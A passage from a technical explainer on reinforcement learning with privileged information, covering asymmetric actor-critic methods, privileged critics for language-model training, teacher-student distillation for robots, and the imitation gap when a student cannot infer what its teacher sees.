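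### What a critic misses if it sees only the state

Pinto and colleagues' critic received the state but not the actor's history. This is a serious flaw when the actor has to gather information, as the two-door game shows.

Many actor-critic methods don't wait for the end of an episode. They estimate an action's advantage after one step, using the critic's value for the next situation in place of the reward still to come:

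$$\delta_t = r_t + V(\text{next situation}) - V(\text{current situation}).$$

In the game, the state $s$ is the location of the prize, and looking costs 1 but doesn't move the prize. With a state-only critic, the estimated advantage of looking is therefore

$$-1 + V(s) - V(s) = -1.$$

The estimate includes the cost of looking but none of the benefit, because the benefit is a change in what the actor knows.

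Suppose the actor always opens the correct door after looking, but looks in only 5% of episodes and guesses in the rest. Its average return is 9 when it looks and 0 when it guesses. A state-only critic trained with the one-step rule settles at the actor's average return over all episodes, $V(s) = 0.05 \times 9 = 0.45$. Looking then gets an advantage of −1, while guessing gets $0 - 0.45 = -0.45$ on average, so training makes looking even rarer. In this game, that happens whenever the actor looks in fewer than one episode in nine.

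In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2022) proved that the difficulty is general. When a policy uses its history, $V(s)$ is usually not well defined, because future reward depends on what the actor has already observed, which the state does not record. Even where $V(s)$ is well defined, its average over the states possible given $h$ generally differs from $V(h)$.

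The bias comes from using $V(s)$ in place of future reward. If training instead uses the actual return, with $V(s)$ only as a baseline, the average update is correct because the actor's next choice can't affect the current state.

Pinto and colleagues' robots avoided the problem for another reason. Baisero and Amato point out that each image showed almost the whole workspace, with nothing blocking the view, so the actor had little need to gather more information.

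### Giving the critic both

Baisero and Amato's repair is to give the critic the history as well as the state. The history determines what the actor will do next, and the state determines how the environment will respond. The new critic estimates $V(h, s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid h, s]$. Averaging it over the states that are possible given the history recovers the ordinary value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V(h, s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid h, s]\big] = \mathbb{E}[G \mid h] = V(h).$$

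For example, an actor that never looks and opens the left door 80% of the time has an expected return of 6 when the prize is on the left and −6 when it is on the right. These average to 0, the correct value for an actor that doesn't know where the prize is. The value of each action averages out in the same way, so letting the critic see the hidden state doesn't change the policy gradient on average.

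With this critic, looking gets proper credit. For the actor that looks 5% of the time, the value is 0.45 before looking and 10 afterwards, so the advantage of looking is $-1 + 10 - 0.45 = 8.55$.

Baisero and Amato compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. One task, Heaven-Hell, resembles the two-door game. The agent stands in a corridor that forks towards two exits, worth 1 and −1. It can find out which is which only by first visiting a priest at a third dead end.

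| Task | Critic sees history | Critic sees state | Critic sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | Fails | Fails | Learns the task |
| Shopping (two sizes) | Learns, but less well or more slowly | Slowly reaches a poor policy | Best |
| Car-Flag | Fails | Does well | Does equally well |
| Cleaner | Does well | Improves, then collapses | Does equally well |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes) | Does well | Fails | Does equally well |

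The researchers also examined the critics' estimates at the fork in Heaven-Hell. The state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The critic with both inputs gave a higher value after the visit.

It is less obvious why the state should help a critic that already has the history, since $V(h)$ is already the correct value to use in the policy gradient. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state is useful as a ready-made summary of the history. A history-only critic has to learn to infer from long sequences of observations which states are likely, and the true state is one sample from that distribution. They argue that, in theory, any other state sampled from the same distribution would work just as well.

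Giving the critic the history usually requires a second neural network to process it. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) proved that the critic can use the actor's memory instead (*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*). The actor's next action depends on the history only through that memory, so the memory and the state together are enough to predict the return. The memory alone isn't enough, because the same memory can occur in different states.

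They tested this with a simulated drone that used a small onboard camera and had ten seconds to catch another drone. Their critic learned faster than one with its own history network. A state-only critic did about as well as theirs in an open arena and only slightly worse in one with a wall that could hide the target. The bias of a state-only critic may therefore do little harm when the actor can see most of what matters.

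It is harder to explain why a critic given the state, the current camera image and the previous action never learned to catch the target. Louette and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic's lack of memory, but the critic given only the state had no memory either, and it did learn.

### What is proved about speed

An update that is correct on average doesn't necessarily speed up learning. To look for a reason it might, Lambrechts and colleagues compared error bounds for two similar algorithms, only one of which gives its critic the state. Their actor has a limited memory $z$, such as its last few observations, instead of the full history. Histories that point to different hidden states can then produce the same memory, which is called aliasing. An actor in the two-door game would have this problem if it remembered that it had looked but not what it saw.

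For a critic that has only the memory, the bound on its error is a sum of four terms:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}.$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$ comes from limited training and shrinks as training continues.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the error that even the best critic of the chosen form would make.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ arises because the critic trains on one mix of situations but relies on its estimates for a different mix a few steps later.
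- $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$ measures how far the probabilities of the hidden states given the memory differ from those given the full history.

When the critic takes the state as an input, its bound has no aliasing term. Training a critic without the state for longer would not remove that term, so seeing the state is an advantage when the actor's memory is poor. If the memory already preserves everything relevant, the aliasing term is zero for both critics, and the analysis gives no reason to expect a benefit.

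Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that another part of the bound may be larger with the asymmetric critic: the residual error that remains after the actor's update is fitted to the critic's values. Before the actor in the two-door game has looked, opening the left door is worth 10 in one state and −10 in the other. The actor can't tell the states apart, so its update has to fit both numbers, whereas a critic without the state would supply their average, 0.

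The proof also assumes that the critic is linear, that the rule for updating the memory is fixed, and that every policy during training keeps visiting the situations the best policy would visit. The second assumption usually fails in practice, because actors learn what to remember. The proof compares only upper limits on the error, so it shows that seeing the state removes one source of error, but not that the total error is smaller.

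Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that the plain asymmetric method can need a super-polynomial number of training episodes, one that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. This is true even for problems in which observations always carry a minimum amount of information about the hidden state. The result applies to the unbiased critic that sees both history and state, when the policy and the critic are stored as tables.

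In each round, the plain method collects some episodes and does computation roughly proportional to their number. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding a nearly optimal policy for these problems takes super-polynomial computation. A method that does little computation per episode must therefore collect a super-polynomial number of episodes.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is to do more computation with each batch of data. Their algorithm uses the privileged states to learn $b(z)$, the approximate probabilities of the hidden states given a short stretch of recent history $z$. It then updates the policy for every possible $z$ at once, including those that didn't occur in the latest episodes:

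$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\!\Big(\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[Q(z, s, a)\big]\Big),$$

where $Q$ is the critic's value for an action and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. This version needs only polynomially many episodes, though its computing time still grows somewhat faster than a polynomial. The same paper proves that copying an expert who sees the state can fail on such problems even with unlimited data.

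### Choosing what the critic sees

Developers often can't supply the full state, but may have an extra camera or a few more sensor readings. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) proved that a critic can also use this partial information without biasing the policy gradient, provided the extra signal $i$ depends only on the state. A critic that sees both the history $h$ and $i$ then has the correct value on average, $\mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}[Q(h, i, a)] = Q(h, a)$. The signal can even be an action recommended by an expert who sees the state. The critic would use the recommendation to predict the return, and the actor would not have to copy it.

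Since all such signals are safe, the developer needs some way to pick a useful one. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests:

- **Before training.** Collect episodes with any exploratory policy, even a random one. Predict both the return and the signal from the history and action, and subtract the predictions. If what remains of the return is statistically related to what remains of the signal, the signal contains something new about future reward.
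- **After training critics.** Train one critic with the signal and one without, then check whether the signal reduces the squared error of the predicted returns on held-out episodes.

They tried both on a randomly generated problem whose state consists of five numbers. The actor sees only the first two, while the reward depends almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. The table shows averages over ten runs. A low p-value is strong evidence that the signal is informative. The last column is the sum of the returns from evaluations throughout training.

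| Extra numbers the critic sees | p-value, test before training | p-value, test after training | Total return (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.17 | 0.40 | 108 |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 0.04 | 108 |
| Fifth | 0.19 | 0.23 | 110 |
| Third and fourth | 0.07 | 0.01 | 107 |
| Third and fifth | 0.11 | 0.12 | 111 |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.04 | 0.003 | 123 |
| All three (full state) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 119 |

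An ordinary critic, with no privileged information, scored 106. Both tests correctly favoured the fourth and fifth numbers together. But the third and fourth together also did very well on the second test, and the policy trained with them was no better than the one trained with the ordinary critic. The tests measure how well a critic can predict returns, and better predictions don't guarantee a better policy. The scores varied by 16,000 to 20,000 between runs, so the small lead over the full state could easily be chance.

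On twelve standard benchmarks, critics with hand-picked partial signals often matched or beat critics with the full state. In Concentration, one of the benchmark games, the full-state critic struggled to learn, probably because its input contained many irrelevant details. But for half of the benchmarks, Ebi and colleagues show only the best of the signals they tried, which biases the results in their method's favor. On Repeat First, one of those benchmarks, the ordinary critic did best.

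### Critics for language models

Many developers of language models had stopped using critics. A common alternative, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every token in an attempt then gets the same credit, including the tokens before a mistake.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared GRPO with training that used either an ordinary or a privileged critic, on a model with 4 billion parameters. The privileged critic gave the best results wherever they tried it, with the largest gain in Sudoku, though they ran each experiment only two or three times. One task was to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. They had no reference solution to give the critic for this task, so they gave it the model's three other attempts at the same problem and the rewards for those attempts. The ordinary critic did slightly worse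 than GRPO here, and the privileged critic did better than both.

*SWEET-RL* (2025) applied the idea to models that work with a user over several turns. Its critic scores each turn using a reference solution, and results were much worse without the solution in its input. The critic also needed a lot of data. With 3,000 training samples, the method did worse than one that learns directly from comparisons between attempts, and it did better only with more samples.

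*Best Practice Critic Optimization* trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems and gave only the critic the reference answers. Rewards on the training problems rose faster, but accuracy on a separate mathematics competition peaked sooner and then fell, a sign of overfitting. With so few training problems, the more effective critic may simply have helped the model fit them sooner.

Venkatraman and colleagues always compare the critic's estimate with the actual final reward, so a poor critic makes their updates noisier but leaves them correct on average. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) replace the final reward with the critic's score, so the model doesn't have to finish every attempt. The critic's errors can then push the model in the wrong direction, even though the reward that trained the critic was correct. To limit this, they use the critic only on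 problems where it has already proved accurate, and they show the critic a solution from an earlier successful attempt when they have one.

Even a perfect critic can judge only the actions the actor tries. In the two-door game, an actor that never looks gets no feedback on looking. A teacher, by contrast, can recommend an action that its student has never taken.

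## How do robots learn from teachers that see more than they do?

Most systems in which a robot learns from a privileged teacher follow the same recipe:

1. Train the teacher in simulation, with the privileged information as an input.
2. Let the student act in the simulator, using only the inputs it will have on the real robot.
3. At every state the student reaches, record the action the teacher would choose there. The simulator supplies the hidden facts the teacher needs.
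4. Train the student to choose the same actions from its own inputs, and repeat from step 2.
5. Put the student on the real robot, without the teacher.

Steps 2 to 4 are an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

### Why the teacher labels the student's own states

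Training the student to imitate recordings of the teacher, which is called behaviour cloning, would be simpler, but the recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. A good driver, for instance, rarely drifts towards the kerb and so rarely has to steer away from it. After a small mistake, the student is in a situation its data don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. *StyleLoco* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2025) calls this compounding error and points out that behaviour cloning gives the student no way to correct itself.

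Suppose a student makes 100 steering decisions and has a 1% chance of going off course at each one. If it never learned how to return, it will be off course for 37 decisions on average. If it can always return at the next decision, the average is about 1. As long as mistakes are rare, the average grows with the square of the number of decisions for a student that can't return, but only in proportion to that number for one that can.

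DAgger teaches the student to return by collecting examples from its own mistakes. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the procedure in formulas. In round $k$, a mixture of the teacher $\pi^*$ and the current student $\hat\pi_k$ controls the episode, and the states it visits form a dataset $D_k$. The next student learns from all the datasets so far. For a student that sees only its history $h$ and a teacher that sees the hidden state $s$, this becomes

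$$\hat\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{(h,s)\, \in\, D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_k} \ell\big(\pi(h),\, \pi^*(s)\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the student's action is from the teacher's.

In one of the original experiments, a human expert supplied the actions for a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A trained teacher network is much more convenient because it can label any number of states with almost no effort. However, it has to output good actions even in states it would never have reached itself.

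### Learning to drive by cheating

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used this recipe in *Learning by Cheating* for driving in a simulated city. They argued that learning to drive from camera images combines two hard problems, learning to see and to act, and that a privileged teacher can separate them.

Their teacher received a bird's-eye map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It learned from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot, and it produced a series of points for the car to steer towards. The researchers also rotated and shifted the map during training, which put the teacher in awkward positions, such as facing the pavement, and taught it to get back into its lane. The student had to predict the same points from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

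The teacher network computed an answer for every possible command at once, so during a left turn the student could also learn what it should do if told to turn right. The table shows how often different versions of the student completed their routes in a town and weather they had not trained in.

| Training method | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Imitating the autopilot directly, with no privileged teacher | 20% |
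| Copying the teacher on recorded drives, for the current command only | 16% |
| The same, plus the student's own drives | 64% |
| Copying the teacher on recorded drives, for all commands | 96% |
| The same, plus the student's own drives | 100% |

The student that copied the teacher on recorded drives did slightly worse than the one with no teacher, so the teacher's better view didn't help by itself. The gains came from a teacher that could show the student what to do in situations and under commands that weren't in the recordings.

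The 20% result also makes the method look better than it was. Earlier systems that imitated an expert directly had added noise to the expert's driving so that the recordings would show the expert recovering, but Chen and colleagues' baseline was trained without this noise. The best of those earlier systems completed 92% of the same routes. On a harder benchmark, which had dense traffic and counted serious collisions as failures, it completed 67%, compared with 85% for Chen and colleagues' student.

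In a later version of the simulator, the student and teacher both completed every route through an empty town in familiar weather. In new weather, the teacher still completed every route, but the student completed only 70%. The teacher's map looks the same in any weather, so the student had presumably learned to act well enough but had trouble seeing in the new conditions.

### Feeling the ground

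A camera shows most of what was on Chen and colleagues' map, but some robots learn without one. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross rough ground with no camera. The student had only joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures the body's orientation and motion. The teacher also received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any pushes that the simulator applied.

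A single sensor reading contains little of this information, but a series of readings can contain a lot. For example, a foot that hits a step stops early, and a foot on slippery ground slides. Privileged information is recoverable if the student can infer it from its own history. Lee and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that the teacher's information was at least partly recoverable, and the student they deployed used the last two seconds of readings.

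A robot can estimate a hidden quantity much better from a history of sensor readings than from a single one. Suppose it carries an unknown load, and each reading equals the load plus independent noise with the same variance as the load. The best estimate from one reading leaves half of the load's variance unexplained, while the best estimate from 50 readings leaves only 1/51, or about 2%. A walking robot keeps getting new readings of the same load, whereas Lopez-Paz and colleagues' students could not benefit from noise-free features because they had only one noisy reading of each feature per example.

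Lee and colleagues checked what the student had inferred by training a separate network to reconstruct the hidden terrain from the student's internal activity. When the left front foot hit a step 16.8 cm high, the network's estimate of the ground in front of the robot rose and became more uncertain. After hitting a step, the foot lifted as high as 22.5 cm, compared with at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, although nobody had programmed this reflex.

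The reconstruction shows that the student's network contained information about the terrain, but not that the student used it. The height of the next stride depended strongly on the leg's joint readings at the moment of the collision, which is better evidence that the student used this information.

The researchers also varied the length of the student's memory from 20 milliseconds to two seconds. Memory length made little difference on even slopes, but students with longer memories could climb higher steps. Those with short memories failed especially often when the hind legs reached the step. By then, the front legs' collision with it was no longer in their memory. When pushed steadily sideways, the robot drifted 35.5% less with the longest memory than with the shortest.

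Without the teacher, a student network with 0.4 seconds of memory didn't learn through reinforcement learning to balance the robot, let alone to climb a slope. The same network learned to walk by copying the teacher. But the researchers ran the student's reinforcement learning with the settings they had used to train the teacher, and other settings might have suited the student's network better.

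The trained student walked through mud, snow and running water, none of which were in the simulator. It also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure.

### Estimating a summary instead of copying actions

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), transferred the teacher's knowledge in a different way. Their system for a cheaper four-legged robot, the A1, has three parts:

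- An encoder $\mu$ compresses 17 facts $e$ about the robot and its surroundings, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into eight numbers, $z = \mu(e)$.
- A base policy chooses the joint positions from $z$, the robot's current state and its previous action. It learns together with the encoder, by reinforcement learning in simulation.
- An adaptation module $\phi$ estimates $z$ from the last half second of states and actions. It learns by minimizing $\|\phi(\text{history}) - \mu(e)\|^2$.

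On the real robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder, and the base policy stays the same. The student therefore only has to learn to estimate the eight numbers, not how to walk. It can estimate them because the joints don't move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the ground and the motors.

Kumar and colleagues also needed data from the states the student itself reached. If the robot had walked with the correct $z$ during data collection, the adaptation module would have been trained only on smooth walking. They instead let the robot walk using the module's own estimates, which were random at first, and trained the module to produce the correct $z$ for the stumbling that followed.

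The real robot never failed in trials on sand, mud, hiking trails and tall grass. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when going down stairs on a trail, although it had not trained on stairs. Kumar and colleagues also tried training a single policy directly on the history, without the two stages. They report that it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, but they give no figures with that remark.

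Estimating a compressed summary is easier than estimating every hidden fact. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors may affect the robot's movement in much the same way. The robot can't tell from its history which is responsible, but it only needs to estimate their combined effect. Because the encoder learns together with the policy, it can drop distinctions that don't affect walking.

Chen and colleagues had instead tried reconstructing everything the teacher sees. One network predicted the full map from the camera image, and a second drove from the predicted map. This system completed 62% of the routes, compared with 100% for the student that copied the teacher's outputs. Slightly unfamiliar images led to wrong maps, and the driving network failed when given those maps. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the map-predicting system learned only from recorded drives.

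Training the student to match the teacher's summary also has drawbacks. The squared error treats all errors in $z$ as equally serious, even those that would hardly change the robot's next step. And Kumar and colleagues trained their base policy only with correct values of $z$, so its training did not reward moving carefully while the estimate was still poor. Copying actions avoids both problems but gives the student less information about why the teacher acted as it did. Lee and colleagues trained their student to match both, with a loss that added its error in predicting the teacher's action to its error in predicting the teacher's summary of the terrain.

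### What the robot hasn't touched yet

A blind robot can infer the shape of the ground only after stepping on it. Lee and colleagues warn that their robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. Cameras and laser scanners can show the ground ahead, but their readings can be wrong in tall grass, snow and water.

Miki and colleagues addressed this problem in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). They added terrain sensing to a learned blind controller and gave the student a "belief encoder" to handle unreliable measurements. The review *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) explains that the policy learns from its inputs how much of the terrain sensing to use. The robot, a later version of ANYmal, can therefore rely more on sensing through its feet when its view of the ground is poor. The researchers deployed it in various natural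 environments.

### Teachers since 2025

Newer systems apply the recipe to more kinds of robot and more kinds of privileged information. Mosbach and Behnke (2025), in *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning*, trained a robot hand to pick a requested object out of clutter. SAM 2, an image model, marks the object in the camera's view but can lose track of it when something blocks the view. Running SAM 2 throughout reinforcement learning would have needed too much computing power, so the teacher learned to grasp from exact object positions. Only the student needed SAM 2, and it has a memory so that it can keep track of an object it can't currently see.

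*MuGen* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to imitate recorded human movements. At each step of an episode, either the teacher or the student controls the robot, and the teacher's share of the steps falls gradually to zero. Switching to the student all at once made training unstable and the final policy worse.

They also tested how much history the student needs. In simulated trials with movements it hadn't trained on, the robot stayed upright 73% of the time with no past observations and 95% with five. But in a variant where the teacher also had some history, increasing the student's past observations from five to ten lowered the rate from 68% to 48%. Feng and colleagues suggest that long histories add noise and may be too much for the network to process. So even when a history contains the missing information, the student may fail to extract it.

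*TAME-Nav* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) measures more directly how much privileged information helps. In it, a four-legged robot learns to find its way around obstacles, some of them moving. The teacher receives noise-free sensor readings and the tracked positions and velocities of up to five moving obstacles. The student receives about a second of noisy laser scans and learns to match the teacher's 16-number summary in the states the student itself visits.

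The full system reached its goal on 78.2% of 600 new simulated maps. Without the obstacle tracks in the teacher's input, success fell to 71.4%. Without the student's history, it fell to 72.6%, probably in part because a single scan can't show how fast an obstacle is moving. The teacher without tracks still had noise-free readings, so the drop of 6.8 percentage points measures the value of the tracks alone, not of having a privileged teacher.

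### A teacher that sees the future

In *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (November 2026), He, Liu and colleagues trained robot arms on recorded demonstrations, which show what happened after each action. The teacher sees the current camera images and eight later ones from each camera, covering the next 32 steps of movement. The student sees only the current images.

The teacher and student share most of one large network. Each condenses its images into its own set of 32 feature vectors, from which the network predicts the next movements. The teacher learns from the demonstrated actions. The student learns from these actions half the time and from the teacher's prediction the other half. It also learns to match the teacher's feature vectors.

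The later images can show things that nobody could have predicted from the current ones. He and colleagues separate these from the things the student could learn. If $r$ is the teacher's set of features, $c$ everything the student can see and $\hat r(c)$ the student's features, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|r - \hat r(c)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big\|r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid c]\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big\|\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \hat r(c)\big\|^2.$$

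The first term on the right is the part of the teacher's features that the student can't recover from the present. The second is the student's own error, which training can reduce. As with other privileged teachers, the student can at best learn an average, in this case over all the futures that might follow from what it sees.

He and colleagues compared versions of the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and on LIBERO-Plus, which contains about 10,000 variations of those tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

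| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO, long tasks only | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained alone | 97.1 | 92.4 | 53.5 |
| Teacher trained alongside, student copies nothing | 97.4 | 93.8 | 62.8 |
| Student copies features only | 97.1 | 93.4 | 59.1 |
| Student copies actions only | 97.5 | 95.0 | 63.1 |
| Student copies both | 98.5 | 97.8 | 63.7 |

On LIBERO-Plus, the full method was ten percentage points better than training the student alone, but nine of those points came from also training the teacher, without the student copying it. This is probably because the teacher and student share a network, so training the teacher also improves the parts the student uses. Copying both features and actions added less than one point, which could be chance, and copying only the features made the result worse. Copying seems to have mattered more on LIBERO's long tasks, where it raised the success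 rate from 93.8% to 97.8%.

This method's student learns only from recorded demonstrations, so it gets no corrections in the states its own mistakes lead to. Those corrections made the most difference for the student that Chen and colleagues trained without the extra commands.

The researchers also tested the method with real robot arms on six tasks, including pouring water and inserting a plug. The method succeeded in 45 of 120 trials, compared with 29 of 120 for Fast-WAM, an existing policy that learns without a privileged teacher. Fast-WAM also differs in how it passes visual information to its action predictor, so the teacher may not account for the whole improvement.

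## When does copying a better-informed teacher fail?

The robots in these experiments could work out much of what their teachers knew by feeling the ground or remembering what they had just seen. Copying fails when the student can't work out what the teacher knows, and it can fail badly when the student would have to take extra actions to get that information.

The two-door game is a simple case. A teacher that sees the prize opens the correct door at once and earns 10. It never pays to look, since looking would cost 1 and tell it nothing new. The student sees only two closed doors. Over many episodes the teacher recommends left and right equally often, and nothing in the student's history predicts which, so the student learns to open each door half the time. It earns 0 on average, although it could have earned 9 by looking first. This loss of 9 is the imitation gap. (Some researchers use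 the term for the difference between the two policies, rather than for the reward it costs.)

DAgger, in which the teacher labels the states that the student reaches, doesn't close the gap. Early in training the student may look by chance, and the teacher's next label then teaches it to open the door where it saw the prize. But the teacher already knows where the prize is, so at the start of every episode it recommends opening a door, and the student's probability of looking approaches zero as training continues. More data doesn't fix this, because it only makes the student copy the teacher more exactly.

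### The student learns an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result: the student learns the teacher's policy averaged over whatever the student cannot see. Let $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ be the teacher's probability of choosing action $a$ in hidden state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ the student's probability after history $h$. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between them. For a given history, the average loss over the states that might lie behind it is

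$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\Big[-\sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid h)\Big] = -\sum_a \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[\pi^*(a \mid s)\big] \log \pi(a \mid h).$$

The two sides are equal because the student's probabilities don't depend on $s$. The right-hand side is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the averaged ones:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[\pi^*(a \mid s)\big].$$

This averaging does no harm in classification, where an average of correct probabilities is also correct. It can do harm when the teacher is choosing actions, because the average of the best actions may not be a good action. If an action is useful only to someone who doesn't know the state, the teacher gives it a probability of zero in every state, so its average probability is also zero.

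Robots often learn to copy continuous actions, such as steering angles, by minimizing squared error, which teaches the student the teacher's average action. If the teacher steers left around an obstacle in half the cases and right in the other half, for reasons the student can't see, the student learns to drive straight at it.

### The lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with a corridor of numbered cells from $-N$ to $N$. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end it is and walks straight there. The student can see only a few cells in each direction, so its best plan is to pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there.

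A student that copies the teacher does much worse. Until it has seen one of the ends, the teacher's advice averages out to going left half the time and right half the time, so the student wanders at random. With $N = 10$ and a view of one cell, the teacher needs 10 steps. The best possible student needs 19 on average, and the copying student needs 91, including 81 spent wandering.

In a two-dimensional version, the researchers varied how far the teacher could see. Each teacher was the best possible policy for its own range of vision, so a short-sighted teacher demonstrated how to search. Students became nearly optimal when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. A teacher that saw even slightly farther made them much worse, although the largest differences in vision didn't always produce the worst students.

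### When the student can keep track of the state

Cai and colleagues prove that copying can fail even with unlimited data, using problems with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. Because there is only one step, the failure doesn't come from a need to gather information. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 measures how informative the observations are, and at 1 they always reveal the state. For any $\gamma$ below 1, there is a problem in which the copying student falls short of the best student by at least about $(1-\gamma)/4$.

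Copying can fail because the teacher's choices show which action is best in each state, but not how much the choice matters. Suppose that in state 1, action A earns 1 and action B earns nothing, while in state 2, B earns 0.01 and A earns nothing. The states are equally likely, and the student's observation identifies the state correctly 85% of the time ($\gamma = 0.7$). The best student always chooses A and earns 0.5 on average. But the teacher recommends B in state 2 as firmly as it recommends A in state 1. A student that chooses each action as often as the teacher recommends it, given the observation, earns only 0.38. Always choosing the action the teacher is more likely to recommend earns 0.43.

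Cai and colleagues also found a condition under which distillation works, which they call the deterministic filter condition. The student must be able to identify the first state from the first observation, and each later state from the previous state, the action it took and the new observation:

$$s_1 = \psi_1(o_1), \qquad s_t = \psi_t(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The functions $\psi_t$ can be unknown at the start of training. The condition holds if every observation reveals the state, or if the last few observations together do. It also holds for a machine that starts in a known state and responds to each action in exactly one way, even if the student sees nothing. The two-door game violates the condition at the first step.

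When the condition holds, a learner can use the simulator's record of the true states to find the $\psi_t$, by noting which state follows each combination of previous state, action and observation. The student then tracks the state with these functions and takes the action the teacher would take in that state. Cai and colleagues proved that the number of training episodes and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the student loses track of the state in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, and each of the $H$ steps gives a reward of at most 1, its return is at most $H\varepsilon$ below the teacher's. Without the privileged states, learning can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $k$, where $k$ is the number of recent observations the student needs to identify the state.

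### When it can only guess

A walking robot with a camera probably doesn't meet this condition exactly. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the hidden state of simulated walking bodies from images, and found persistent errors, especially early in an episode. Some of these errors may have come from the networks rather than missing information. The researchers therefore asked what happens when observations nearly always reveal the state.

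Their model is called a perturbed Block MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) At each step, the observation identifies the state with probability $1 - \delta$. With probability $\delta$ it can be anything, including an observation that normally belongs to another state. Song and colleagues measure the student's uncertainty by its decodability error,

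$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\big],$$

where $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given everything the student has seen. This is the chance that the student's best guess about the state is wrong. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a student that averages the teacher's policy correctly falls short of the teacher by at most twice the sum of these errors over the episode.

How quickly the errors add up depends on whether the hidden state changes predictably. If each action has only one possible result, every new observation helps confirm the earlier ones, and the error shrinks exponentially as the episode goes on. Mistakes are then likely only in the first few steps, so the total loss is of order $\delta$ however long the episode lasts, provided the student remembers enough observations.

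Random changes can prevent this. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new state at random at every step, so earlier observations contain no information about the current state and a longer memory would not help. With $\delta = 1\%$ and 100 steps, a student could misidentify the state at least once in 63% of episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning works well in this environment because each step is a separate problem, and the student only has to learn which action earns the most on average after each observation.

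This proof covers how closely the student can reproduce the teacher's behaviour. It doesn't show how much of the teacher's extra reward any student could earn, so the shortfall may be larger than the imitation gap.

Song and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated tasks: a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. The teacher received the exact state, and the student usually received the last three camera images. They compared distillation with reinforcement learning that used only the images. When movements were perfectly predictable, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time, even counting the teacher's training. Copying recorded demonstrations worked for the walker but fell behind on the two harder tasks.

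They then added random noise to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger and overtook it at higher noise levels. Giving the student more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though training took longer, and it didn't help distillation. These results fit the theory, but a related measurement doesn't. The researchers estimated how much the student lost by seeing only its most recent images, a loss that should limit reinforcement learning. The estimate was highest for the dog, the task on which reinforcement learning came closest to the best result.

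### A clumsier teacher can be better to copy

A student can confuse two states without harm if the teacher would do the same thing in both, so a teacher that behaves similarly in similar states is easier to copy. Song and colleagues therefore replace the decodability error with an action-prediction error, which measures the student's uncertainty about the teacher's action rather than about the state.

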